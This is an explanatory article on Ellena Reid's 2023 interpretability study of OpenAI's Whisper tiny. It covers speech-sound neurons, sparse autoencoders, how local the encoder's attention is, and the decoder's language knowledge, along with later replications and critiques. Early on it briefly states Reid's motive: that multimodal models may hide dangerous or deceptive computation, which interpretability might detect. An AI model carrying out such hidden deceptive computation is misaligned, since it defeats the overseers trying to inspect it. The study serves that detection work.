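# "Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper": Ellena Reid's 2023 study of what a speech-recognition model represents

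## What did the study examine, and with what tools?

Whisper is a family of speech-recognition models, released by OpenAI in 2022, that turn audio into written transcripts. In September 2023 Ellena Reid published *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a study of what the smallest of these models, Whisper tiny, computes internally. The study is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts represent and compute. Until then, most researchers in that field had studied text or image models.

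Reid did the work in the Summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a seminar and research programme that pairs scholars with established mentors in AI alignment. According to MATS's *Summer 2023* page, the cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, with four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. Her mentor was Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. She published the study on her blog on 5 September, with audio clips, and posted it to the forum LessWrong on 24 September under the name EllenaR.

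Reid made three claims. Units inside the encoder, the half of Whisper that processes the sound, respond to things a person can recognise by ear, many of them single speech sounds. The encoder's attention is highly local, so each moment of audio draws mostly on the moments around it. The decoder, the half that writes the transcript, behaves like a weak language model when it receives no sound.

Reid studied a transcription model because she was worried about future multimodal models. GPT-4 already accepted images as well as text, and she expected its successors to handle audio and video too. Such a model first turns its inputs into internal representations. Its "more cognitive parts", as she called them, then process these representations. Any dangerous computation would happen in those parts, but she argued that if researchers cannot understand the representations going in, it is "unlikely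 that we can understand the potentially dangerous bits". She believed her study was the first on a model joining audio and text, and described it as a first step towards techniques that could detect dangerous or deceptive computation in multimodal models.

### From sound to transcript

Whisper is a standard encoder-decoder transformer, a network that passes a sequence of vectors through stacks of similar layers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, used an existing architecture because they wanted to study the effect of the training data separately from any effect of a new design. Whisper tiny has 39 million parameters, with four layers in the encoder and four in the decoder. The largest model in the original family has 1,550 million parameters and 32 layers in each half.

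One of Reid's test clips is the opening of the interview show *Hot Ones*, which begins "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions". Whisper always works on 30 seconds at a time, so a shorter clip needs padding. The software resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements a second and computes a spectrogram from them. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond window and computes the logarithm of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by dividing low frequencies more finely than high ones. Thirty seconds of sound become a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers.

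Two small convolutional layers then slide along the grid, each covering three neighbouring steps at a time, and turn it into a sequence of vectors with 384 numbers each. The second layer moves two steps at a time, which halves the 3,000 positions to 1,500, so each position stands for 20 milliseconds of audio. Each vector draws on about 65 milliseconds of sound, because the windows and filters overlap. Whisper adds a signal that marks each vector's place in the clip and sends all 1,500 through the four encoder layers, which produce 1,500 audio embeddings, also with 384 numbers each. The first 50 embeddings correspond to the first second of the *Hot Ones* clip, which contains the words "hot ones".

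The decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It starts from a few special tokens that mark the beginning of the transcript, name the language and specify the task (transcription, or translation into English). It then predicts the next token, appends it and repeats until it predicts an end marker. The audio can affect the transcript only through cross-attention. In each layer, the decoder uses the text so far to compute a weight for each of the 1,500 audio embeddings, then takes in their weighted average.

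Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts. Of this, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English text. They filtered out transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, and kept some segments with no speech. Neither half of the model was first trained on text alone. This matters for Reid's third claim because the decoder must have learned any patterns of English from transcripts.

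### Inside a layer

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, one encoder layer performs two updates (leaving out the normalisation before each):

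$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{Attention}_i(x_1,\dots,x_{1500}), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Whisper tiny has six attention heads per layer, which work in parallel. In each head, every position $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the position doing the reading produces a query $q_i$. The match between query and key sets the weight:

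$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Whisper also rescales the products before the softmax, but this doesn't affect the argument. The head then passes $r_i$ through another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The architecture doesn't restrict encoder attention to nearby positions, so any of the 1,500 positions can draw on any other.

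The second update, the MLP or feed-forward block, processes one position at a time. It multiplies the 384 numbers by a matrix to get 1,536, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 384. Each of the 1,536 intermediate units is a neuron. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so a neuron's activation is high when the incoming vector matches the pattern in its weights. The encoder has 6,144 neurons in all. Reid labelled the first 50 in the third layer, which her post calls "block.2" because the code numbers layers from zero.

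Reid hoped to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. For a speech model, an obvious candidate is the phoneme, a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the first sound of "mug" against "rug". Her basic method was to run 10,000 two-second clips (about five and a half hours of audio) through the model and pick out the clips on which each neuron responded most strongly, called its maximally activating examples. She then turned up the volume around the moment when the response peaked. A listener who hears an "m" at that moment in clip after clip has grounds for calling the neuron an "m" neuron, at least for its strongest responses.

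### Why neurons, and why not always neurons

A network could spread "m" over hundreds of units, so a single neuron need not mean anything. The reason to look at neurons is the nonlinearity, as an example with two units shows. ReLU, a simpler function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to the vector (2, −1), it gives (2, 0). If the vector is first rotated by ninety degrees to (1, 2), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (2, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. Because the function acts on each coordinate separately, it may encourage training to place features along the coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee this.

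The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so if every vector in the stream were rotated and the matrices were rotated to compensate, the model would produce the same transcripts from different internal values. An individual coordinate of the stream therefore need not represent anything. Konstantine Sadov, who later repeated part of Reid's work, makes the same argument from Whisper's code in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*.

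In practice the symmetry is imperfect. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter text model and found extreme values, which random directions would not produce, in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models learned equally well and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They mainly suspect that the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper with a close variant, AdamW, so its stream may well have some special coordinates too, though that would still be far from having one feature per coordinate.

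Even neurons in a privileged basis are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several distinct things. One explanation is superposition. A space of 384 dimensions has room for only 384 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are *almost* at right angles. If each feature is absent most of the time, a network can give features these overlapping directions, because two that interfere will seldom be present together. Any one neuron would then respond partly to several features. It seems reasonable to expect this in speech, since a speaker produces only a few of the possible sounds in any 20 milliseconds.

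### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with the coordinates, a researcher has to search for them. Reid used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The method was new. Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture had tried it on artificial data in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which Sharkey co-authored, gave a fuller treatment and came out in the same month as Reid's study.

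Let $x$ be an activation vector, for Whisper tiny a list of 384 numbers. Cunningham and colleagues compute

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The rows of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary entries $f_i$, each a direction of length one, and there are usually more of them than $x$ has numbers. The coefficient $c_i$ is the amount of entry $i$ in the vector, $b$ is a list of learned thresholds, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this loss small over many activations:

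$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, and its weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes them.

In a toy case, the vectors have two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, pointing 120 degrees apart: $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $f_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The thresholds are zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1, far higher than in practice. If the second feature is present at strength 2 and the others are absent, then $x = (-1, 1.73)$. Multiplying by $M$ gives (−1, 2, −1), and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so $c = (0, 2, 0)$. The reconstruction $2f_2$ is exactly $x$, and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The same $x$ also equals $f_1 + 3f_2 + f_3$, because the three directions sum to zero, but that description has a loss of 0.5, so the penalty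 favours the description with a single entry.

In the same example, the method is less accurate when the first and second features are both present at strength 1. Multiplying by $M$ then gives (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the autoencoder finds the right two features but at half their strength, with a squared error of 0.25. This is why features that often occur together are hard to separate. The penalty also biases the strengths downwards, even when only one feature is present. In the first case, a coefficient of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the loss at the true value of 2.

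The researchers knew the real features in Conjecture's artificial data, and the autoencoder recovered them when $\alpha$ was within a roughly tenfold range. When $\alpha$ was too small, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well but still learn the wrong directions. The real features of an actual model are unknown, so low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence that the entries mean anything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a language model describe each entry, then tested how well the description predicted the entry's activations. On a small text model, with 150 entries per method, SAE entries scored well above the original coordinates and other decompositions in the early layers, but had almost no advantage by the final layer.

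The basic method has changed little. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) apply it to two larger Whisper models. They use one matrix to compute the coefficients and another to rebuild the vector, and their dictionaries are eight times as wide as the activations. They also use the dictionary for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs to change its output. To do this, they alter a coefficient, rebuild the vector and let Whisper continue from there.

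Reid trained SAEs on the encoder's residual stream and published examples from the third and fourth layers, but she did not give the size of the dictionaries or the value of $\alpha$. She used the dictionaries only for listening, treating each entry as if it were a neuron and playing back the clips on which its coefficient was largest.

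## Do the encoder's neurons and learned features stand for speech sounds?

### Fifty neurons, labelled by ear

Reid labelled each neuron by listening to the clips on which it responded most strongly. These responses were rare extremes among about a million per neuron, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound in her 10,000 clips.

Her table covers the first 50 neurons in the third layer. She labelled 40 of them, and 37 of the labels are speech sounds:

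| What Reid heard at the peak | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One speech sound | 23 | "m", "r", "p" (two neurons), "w" (three neurons) |
| Several alternatives, or a longer stretch of speech | 14 | "b/d", "j/ch/sh", "vowels", "st", "the", "air" |
| Something other than speech | 3 | white noise (two neurons), a microphone turning on |
| No label | 10 | |

The labels use ordinary spelling, so they don't correspond exactly to phonemes. For example, "c" and "q" often spell the same sound, and "a" spells several. The two versions of the post also label neuron 16 differently, with a lower-case "l" on LessWrong and a capital "I" on Reid's blog. This is probably a typing slip, but the two letters spell quite different sounds.

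Fifty neurons are 3.3% of the 1,536 in that layer and 0.8% of those in the whole encoder. They should still be a fairly representative sample of the layer, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with their weights, would leave the model's output unchanged. If Reid judged every neuron correctly by ear, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of speech-sound neurons in the layer is about 60% to 84%.

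She gave much less evidence for the other layers. The three neurons she published from the fourth layer responded to "said", "way/wait" and "f". When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked about the rest of the encoder, Reid replied that she couldn't find any "listenable" features in the first two layers. She guessed that neurons there respond to frequency patterns that a person wouldn't recognise as a sound. Her statement that "neurons in the MLP layers of the encoder are highly interpretable" therefore applies, at best, to the later half of the encoder.

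The entries she published from her sparse autoencoders respond to much the same kinds of sound as the neurons. Three come from the third layer ("an/in/on", the "I" of "time" and the "l" of "lost") and three from the fourth ("r", "n" and "p"). Five of the six have index numbers between 1 and 6, which suggests that she started at the beginning of each dictionary and didn't have to search far. But she did not report how many entries she listened to or how many she could not interpret, so there is no figure to compare with the neurons' 37 out of 50.

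Listening only to the clips that activate a neuron most can make it look simpler than it is. Reid also played clips from lower ranges of activation for neurons 1 and 3 of the third layer. At the top of the range, each neuron seemed to respond to a single phoneme, but over the whole range neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". She therefore called both polysemantic.

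This is a mild kind of polysemanticity. The label "c/q" suggests a hard "c", which a speaker makes with the same tongue movement as "g"; only the vibration of the vocal cords differs. "Ch" and "j" differ in the same way, and "ch" ends in a sound much like "sh". Neuron 3 may represent a category broader than the phoneme.

### What listening leaves open

Reid noted that her reliance on examples from a dataset could bias the features towards whatever the dataset contains. The alternative, which she left to future work, is to start from an arbitrary input and adjust it step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible, as Google's DeepDream did with images.

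The lack of a baseline seems more serious. Similar sounds produce similar vectors in almost any network, so the few positions out of a million that lie furthest along *any* direction may well sound alike. A fair test would repeat the listening with random directions, or with neurons from an untrained copy of Whisper. A second listener would hear these clips mixed with the original ones, without knowing which were which. If the listener gave a phoneme label to half of the random directions, 37 out of 50 would be much less impressive.

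Earlier work gives some reason to worry about this. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) compared trained speech models with randomly initialised ones. For a transformer trained for speech recognition, most measures found phonemes much more clearly in the trained network than in the random one. But for a recurrent network trained to match speech with images, a classifier that worked on short stretches of sound did about as well on the random network as on the trained one. Whisper is closer to the transformer, which is somewhat reassuring, but these results don't show how Reid's method would have scored on random directions.

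The dictionaries of learned features also need to be compared with a random baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such baselines by freezing parts of an autoencoder at random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. A dictionary entry that responds to "r" sounds is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned an "r" feature through training.

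A stricter version of Reid's table exists for some other models, which learn from audio without transcripts. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) calculates how often each feed-forward neuron is active together with each speech sound, and discards the neurons that fall below a baseline probability.

Reid also ran no causal test on the neurons. Even if neuron 0 responds only to "m", later layers might not use its output. A direct test would be to silence the neuron and check whether Whisper gets more "m" words wrong than it does with no neuron silenced or with a different one silenced.

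### A second listener

Sadov repeated the neuron experiment in late 2024 using LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The strongest responses of the first 50 neurons matched Reid's table, so her labels probably didn't come from a quirk of her clips. However, he knew her labels when he checked them, and he doesn't report how many agreed.

In his code repository, *FREUD*, Sadov suggested that neuron 38, which Reid had labelled "microphone turning on", might respond to the start of an exclamation. Neuron 1110 in the same layer responded before pauses where a transcript would have a comma. Single coordinates of the residual stream did not correspond to any recognisable sound, as expected, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

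Sadov then found that neuron 0's most negative values also occurred on "m" sounds. If the neuron measured how much "m" there is, those values should occur on sounds unlike "m". The other neurons in the table appeared to follow the same pattern. In neuron 1, he also noticed short negative stretches, between −0.17 and −0.15, just before and after strong positive peaks. He took all this as evidence that the neurons don't encode sounds linearly.

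GELU, the function that produces these activations, may offer a simpler explanation. Its output reaches its minimum, about −0.17, when its input is about −0.75. An input of −3, which indicates a much worse match, gives an output of only −0.004. So the most negative activations come from moderate mismatches, such as the edge of an "m", rather than from sounds nothing like an "m".

The same curve could produce the negative stretches around a peak. If the input to GELU rises from −3 to 2 as a sound begins and falls back to −3 as the sound ends, it passes −0.75 in both directions, so the outputs are roughly −0.004, −0.17, 1.95, −0.17, −0.004. If this happened, Sadov's observations are compatible with a neuron whose *input* tracks the sound quite closely. Plotting the neuron's inputs would show whether it did.

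He was also less convinced than Reid that neuron 1 is polysemantic. At lower positive levels he heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr", which all sound a bit like "j", so the activation might measure how confident the model is that it has detected a "j". Reid's clips fit both readings equally well. Testing the neuron on a clear "sh" and a badly mumbled "j" would help to tell the readings apart, because only the mumbled "j" should leave the model very uncertain about whether the sound is a "j".

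Sadov trained a sparse autoencoder on the third layer's residual stream. Its dictionary had only 200 entries, fewer than the 384 numbers in each vector, and he thought this was probably too few to give every feature its own entry. Many entries responded to groups of similar sounds, such as "ch/sh", and one responded to the boundaries between words even where there was no silence. Entry 30 responded to "th". To test its effect, he turned it down on one LibriSpeech clip, and "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript.

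That is the right kind of experiment, but he ran it on a single clip and reports no comparison with turning down a different entry by the same amount. In a second example, from Whisper large-v3, he found an entry that responds to gaps between words where one would expect a comma. When he turned it up a hundredfold on the same clip, the transcript filled with commas. General damage to the model might well make it lose a sound, but is less likely to make it add one particular punctuation mark.

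### From listening to measurement

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale. They trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns without transcripts. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active at any moment.

They tested whether the same entries recur when training starts from different random values, because an entry that appears in only one run is more likely to be an accident of that run. They counted an entry as recurring if there was an entry in the second run for which the moments when both were active made up over half of the moments when either was.

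They report that more than half of the entries recur, but their counts for this test are for HuBERT. On LibriSpeech, the share exceeds half in only two of the five layers they list, with 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. It is 7% in the first layer. For Whisper, they compare an earlier and a later stage of the same training run, which is a much weaker test, so the stability of Whisper's entries remains largely unknown.

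They did test Whisper small on phonemes. Alignment software marked which phoneme a speaker was producing at each moment in 1,000 recordings. They labeled an entry with a phoneme if that phoneme was present for more than half of the moments when the entry was active. This is a demanding condition because no phoneme takes up close to half of ordinary speech. On a test set of 1,000 recordings, entries in the last encoder layer identified the phoneme with 0.92 accuracy.

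The scoring rule was lenient, however. A moment counted as correct if *at least one* active entry had the right label, even if many others had wrong ones. Suppose that all 50 active entries carried labels drawn at random from 40 equally common phonemes. The chance of at least one match would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{50} \approx 0.72$$

The true chance level could be well above or below this, because some entries have no label and some phonemes are far more common than others. The 0.92 is hard to interpret without knowing that level. It suggests that many entries prefer particular phonemes, but a listener who inspected one active entry at random would be right much less often.

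A further experiment used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. Aparin and colleagues ranked the entries by how well they distinguished the letter "A" from the others, then deleted them in that order. After each deletion they retrained a classifier to see whether it could still recognise the letter. They had to delete 1,152 entries, about 19% of the dictionary, before "A" was almost entirely gone. Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had deleted over 27%. (The detailed plots in the appendix are for HuBERT's last layer, so this too may not be a result about Whisper.)

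The 19% figure depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, deleting 160 to 400 entries was enough. The researchers preferred the version without the penalty because it can use any remaining trace of the letter, although they admit it was numerically unstable, with more entries than training examples.

The reverse experiment started with no entries and added the best ones first. One or two were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. So a single unit can detect a speech sound well even though the network carries the same information in hundreds of other places. Reid's method finds such detectors but cannot show whether the rest of the model depends on them, and the deletion experiment gives some reason to expect that removing one would change little.

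In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra found that a small subset of HuBERT's dictionary entries consistently lined up with phonetic events, which is compatible with Reid's result. Reid's examples may come from a similar subset, since she did not publish the entries she couldn't label.

### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

The best causal evidence comes from an attempt to stop Whisper from hallucinating, which means writing fluent sentences when a recording contains no speech, as it sometimes does. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the dictionary entries when Whisper small would mistake a non-speech clip for speech. They then took the 100 entries that most influenced the classifier's predictions and shifted each one in the opposite direction while Whisper ran.

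Averaged over three datasets, steering with the dictionary cut false detections of speech from 37% of clips to 11%, while word errors on clear speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering along a single direction, computed without a dictionary, cut false detections only to about 22%. Some of the dictionary's advantage may have come from the reconstruction itself, because on one dataset, passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any entry cut false detections from 51% to 36%. Tripling the steering shifts almost eliminated false detections, but Whisper then got 98.4% of words wrong on real speech.

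In a follow-up from June 2026, Aparin and colleagues steered only 25 entries, all in the last encoder layer, and tested the result on 26,963 non-speech clips. They counted a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's own filters let it through as speech. The results for Whisper small were:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 72.63% | 14.11% |
| Word errors, LibriSpeech, clear recordings | 3.50% | 4.45% |
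| Word errors, LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 10.28% | 11.34% |
| Word errors, FLEURS (English) | 9.60% | 12.38% |
| Character errors, FLEURS (Chinese) | 21.96% | 79.01% |
| Character errors, AISHELL-1 (Chinese) | 26.98% | 92.98% |

The steered model is moderately worse at transcribing English and useless for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues think it fails on Chinese partly because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese speech. The hallucination rate alone can also be misleading. Steering in the first layer lowered it to 0.89% but raised the English word error rate above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors.

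These experiments are far larger than Sadov's, and they leave little doubt that changing a few dictionary entries can change whether Whisper treats a sound as speech. But they provide little evidence that the entries stand for phonemes, because the researchers chose entries that predicted hallucination, regardless of whether they respond to particular speech sounds.

### Detectors and spread-out codes

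*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, an audit by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined seven audio encoders, including a Whisper model. It measured how many dictionary entries carry the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model that links sounds to text descriptions, the average was about eight. The speech encoders spread the evidence over more entries, and those entries were more polysemantic.

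Batra and colleagues also trained transcoders, networks that use sparse features to predict one layer's representation from the layer before it. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance, but in Whisper the researchers found no route between layers that was specific to a single class of sound. Across all the models, reconstruction quality correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.123).

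The audit covers tasks such as recognising sound events, music and emotion in speech, so it does not directly contradict Reid. A network could spread "angry voice" over hundreds of entries and still have a neuron that responds to "m". But the difficulty of erasing the letter "A" suggests that speech sounds can also be spread over many entries.

"Highly interpretable" fairly describes the strongest responses in Whisper tiny's third layer, where Reid gave speech-sound labels to 37 of 50 neurons and Sadov heard much the same. It is too strong for the encoder as a whole, because the first two layers showed no such responses. Nor do the labels show that Whisper *uses* neuron 0 to recognise an "m". Later papers sometimes overstate Reid's work. *Beyond Transcription*, by Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, calls Reid's post "the first large-scale interpretability analysis" of Whisper, though its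 table covers only 50 neurons, labelled by one listener.

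## How local is the encoder's attention, and how much language does the decoder know?

Reid's second claim is that the encoder's attention is "highly localized". She contrasted it with attention in language models, which often depends on what a word means rather than on how near it is. An "m" lasts roughly a tenth of a second, so the encoder could detect one from a handful of neighbouring positions, but telling apart two words that sound alike may take more of the sentence.

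### Tracing attention through the layers

An attention map records how much each position reads from every other position in one layer. The fourth layer's map alone is a poor guide to which sounds matter, because by then each vector already contains material from elsewhere. Reid combined the maps of all the layers with a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed mainly for models that join images and text. It keeps a running table $R$ of how relevant each position is to each other one:

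$$\bar{A}_t = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_t \odot A_t)^{+}\big], \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + \bar{A}_t R_{t-1}$$

$A_t$ holds the attention weights in layer $t$, and $\nabla A_t$ measures how much a chosen model output would change if each weight rose slightly. Multiplying the two entry by entry ($\odot$) discounts large weights that hardly affect the output. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. $R_0$ is the identity matrix, because at the start each position contains only its own information. Reid's formula, which she calls a rough equivalent, doesn't set negative products to zero. She doesn't say which output she used for the gradient.

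Multiplying by $R_{t-1}$ tracks indirect influence. Suppose in each of two layers, position 2 reads only from position 1 and position 3 only from position 2, with a weighted attention of 0.5 each time. After one layer, position 1 has no relevance to position 3. In the second layer, position 3 reads from position 2, which now contains some of position 1, so position 1's relevance to position 3 becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

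In Reid's plot, relevance stays close to the diagonal during the speech, so each position depends mainly on its neighbours. The speech ends at about position 500, ten seconds in. All later positions contain only padding and attend back to the end of the speech, which is about twenty seconds away for the last of them. Attention over the padding therefore isn't local.

### Narrowing the window

Reid then forced the attention to be local by masking the encoder's attention scores so that each position could attend only to the $k$ nearest positions on either side. She transcribed the *Hot Ones* clip at five values of $k$. Each position covers 20 milliseconds, so $k = 75$ allows attention up to 1.5 seconds in each direction. She gives 750 as the normal value, although the first position would need $k = 1{,}499$ to reach the last.

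| $k$ | Reach per layer, each side | Reach over four layers | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | whole clip | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings" |
| 100 | 2 s | 8 s | First nine words right, then "what feeding, eating hot wings" and an added "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today" |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6 s | "Hot ones" missing; "with celebrities and their hot questions"; a similar added ending |
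| 50 | 1 s | 4 s | "celebrities enter hot questions", then "what leading" twice and "what are we" |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Nothing |

Reid concluded that the restriction has "minimal effects on performance" and called the transcripts at $k = 75$ reasonably accurate. That seems generous, since compared with the original 14 words, there are three missing, wrong or extra words at $k = 100$ and eight at $k = 75$, not counting the added endings.

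The show's host is Sean Evans, so "Shana Evans" in the added endings looks like a garbled version of his introduction. Perhaps the clip continues past "wings" and the original transcript is incomplete. Or perhaps Whisper learned the introduction from other episodes and the decoder added it though it wasn't in the audio. The post doesn't establish which explanation is right, and with only one clip, the answer affects how bad the narrow windows look.

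The table's third column matters more for the claim about locality, because the window limits attention only within each layer and the reach adds up across layers. At $k = 75$, information can travel 1.5 seconds in each of the four layers, so a final embedding can draw on sound up to six seconds away on either side, which covers most of the speech in this clip. The test therefore can't show that an embedding depends only on the nearest second or two. It could also exaggerate the need for context, since Whisper had never run with a mask before and the unfamiliar conditions may have caused some of the errors.

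Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *WhisperKit*, though on a much larger model, Whisper Large v3 Turbo. They divided the 30 seconds into blocks and retrained the encoder with no attention between blocks, so information could not pass from one block to another however many layers there were. On clear LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate was 1.93% without blocks, 2.25% with 15-second blocks, 3.39% with 10-second blocks and 25.58% with 5-second blocks. When each 5-second block could also read from the blocks before it, the rate was only 2.32%. So the large encoder can do without most of the audio that comes later, but it does badly if it loses everything earlier every 5 seconds.

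Reid also qualified her claim in a reply to Neel Nanda. Nanda predicted that most but not all heads would be highly local, and suggested measuring how far each one attends. Reid answered that this looked true, and that about four of the six heads in each layer are local enough to restrict to $k = 10$ without harm. One or two others in each layer reach further, and masking these causes the errors. She gave no figures for individual heads.

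The averaging in the relevance formula tends to hide heads that attend widely. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 positions gives each a weight of 0.002, while one that attends evenly to five neighbours gives each 0.2. The weights sum to 1 in both cases, but on a plot the second head appears as a bright line and the first is almost invisible. Reid's evidence supports saying that most encoder heads are local, but not that encoder attention as a whole is local, because her own test found non-local heads to be indispensable.

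### Cutting words out of a transcript

In a third experiment, Reid edited the encoder's output rather than the encoder itself. She ran the encoder on padding alone and saved the resulting embeddings. She then encoded the *Hot Ones* clip and replaced some of its embeddings with those from padding before passing them to the decoder. Replacing the first 50, which cover one second, removed "hot ones" from the transcript and left the rest intact.

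In her other example, Reid replaced embeddings 150 to 175, which cover the audio from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. The new transcript was "hot ones. The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings." Reid reports that "hot questions" disappeared, but "answer" is missing too. Saying all three words, which have five syllables, in half a second would be about twice the speed of ordinary talk, so at least one of them probably extended beyond the replaced section. The edit is less precise than Reid's heading ("We can precisely remove words") suggests.

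It does show that the decoder reads locally. The decoder could not write "hot questions" without those 25 embeddings, even with the other 1,475. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found cross-attention heads in Whisper medium that also read locally. They selected ten of the model's 384 heads by how concentrated their attention was, without using the correct timings, and fed the decoder its transcript letter by letter. On the TIMIT recordings, the timings from these heads scored 80.7 out of 100 when a word's end had to be within 50 milliseconds of the true one, and 94.7 when it had to be within 100 milliseconds. Most of the 384 heads were not useful for this, so only a minority read locally.

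Neither result shows that the encoder computed the embeddings locally, because four layers of attention had already mixed context into every vector before Reid made her cut. Embedding 160 might depend on "celebrities", a second earlier, and the cut would remove that contribution along with the rest of the vector. To test the encoder, one would have to silence the half second in the recording itself, run the encoder again and measure which of the other embeddings change.

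### The decoder over empty audio

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. To see how far the decoder can do this alone, Reid gave the encoder only padding. She then started the decoder with its usual special tokens followed by one word, as if it had already transcribed that word. For a variety of words, she plotted the 20 most likely next tokens and found that they reflected bigrams, pairs of words that often occur together.

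She gives no measure of how closely the predictions match the frequencies of word pairs in real text. She also gives the decoder only one word of context, so the test can only show whether it knows what tends to follow that word. Comparing prompts that end in the same word but begin differently would show whether the decoder uses longer contexts.

Reid also examined the decoder's token embeddings, the vectors that represent words. She ranked them by cosine similarity, which is highest for vectors that point the same way. The 20 nearest neighbours of "rug" included "lug", "mug" and "tug". In general, she found a mixture of rhymes and words with related meanings. Her explanation is that when the audio sounds like "rug", the model should allow for the possibility that the speaker said "mug". This is plausible because Whisper uses the same vectors to score its output. Words with similar vectors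 get similar scores, so an unclear sound can raise the scores of all the rhymes together. But the rhymes reflect what words sound like, and Reid told a commenter that a language model trained on text would have no such use for them. The neighbours of "rug" are therefore weak evidence of how well the decoder predicts language.

She also examined neurons in the decoder's first layer, using the same 10,000 clips as for the encoder's phoneme neurons. She published the top examples for three of the layer's 1,536:

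- Neuron 10 responds to food. All ten clips fit, among them "cheese", "this salad" and "after dinner".
- Neuron 12 responds to numbers, particularly ones like "the 8th" and "of 16th". Nine of the ten clips contain a number. The other is "Amen Perth", which suggests that the letters or sound of "th" may be part of what the neuron detects.
- Neuron 14 responds to verbs for moving things, such as "throw", "shaking" and "swept". She lists nine clips.

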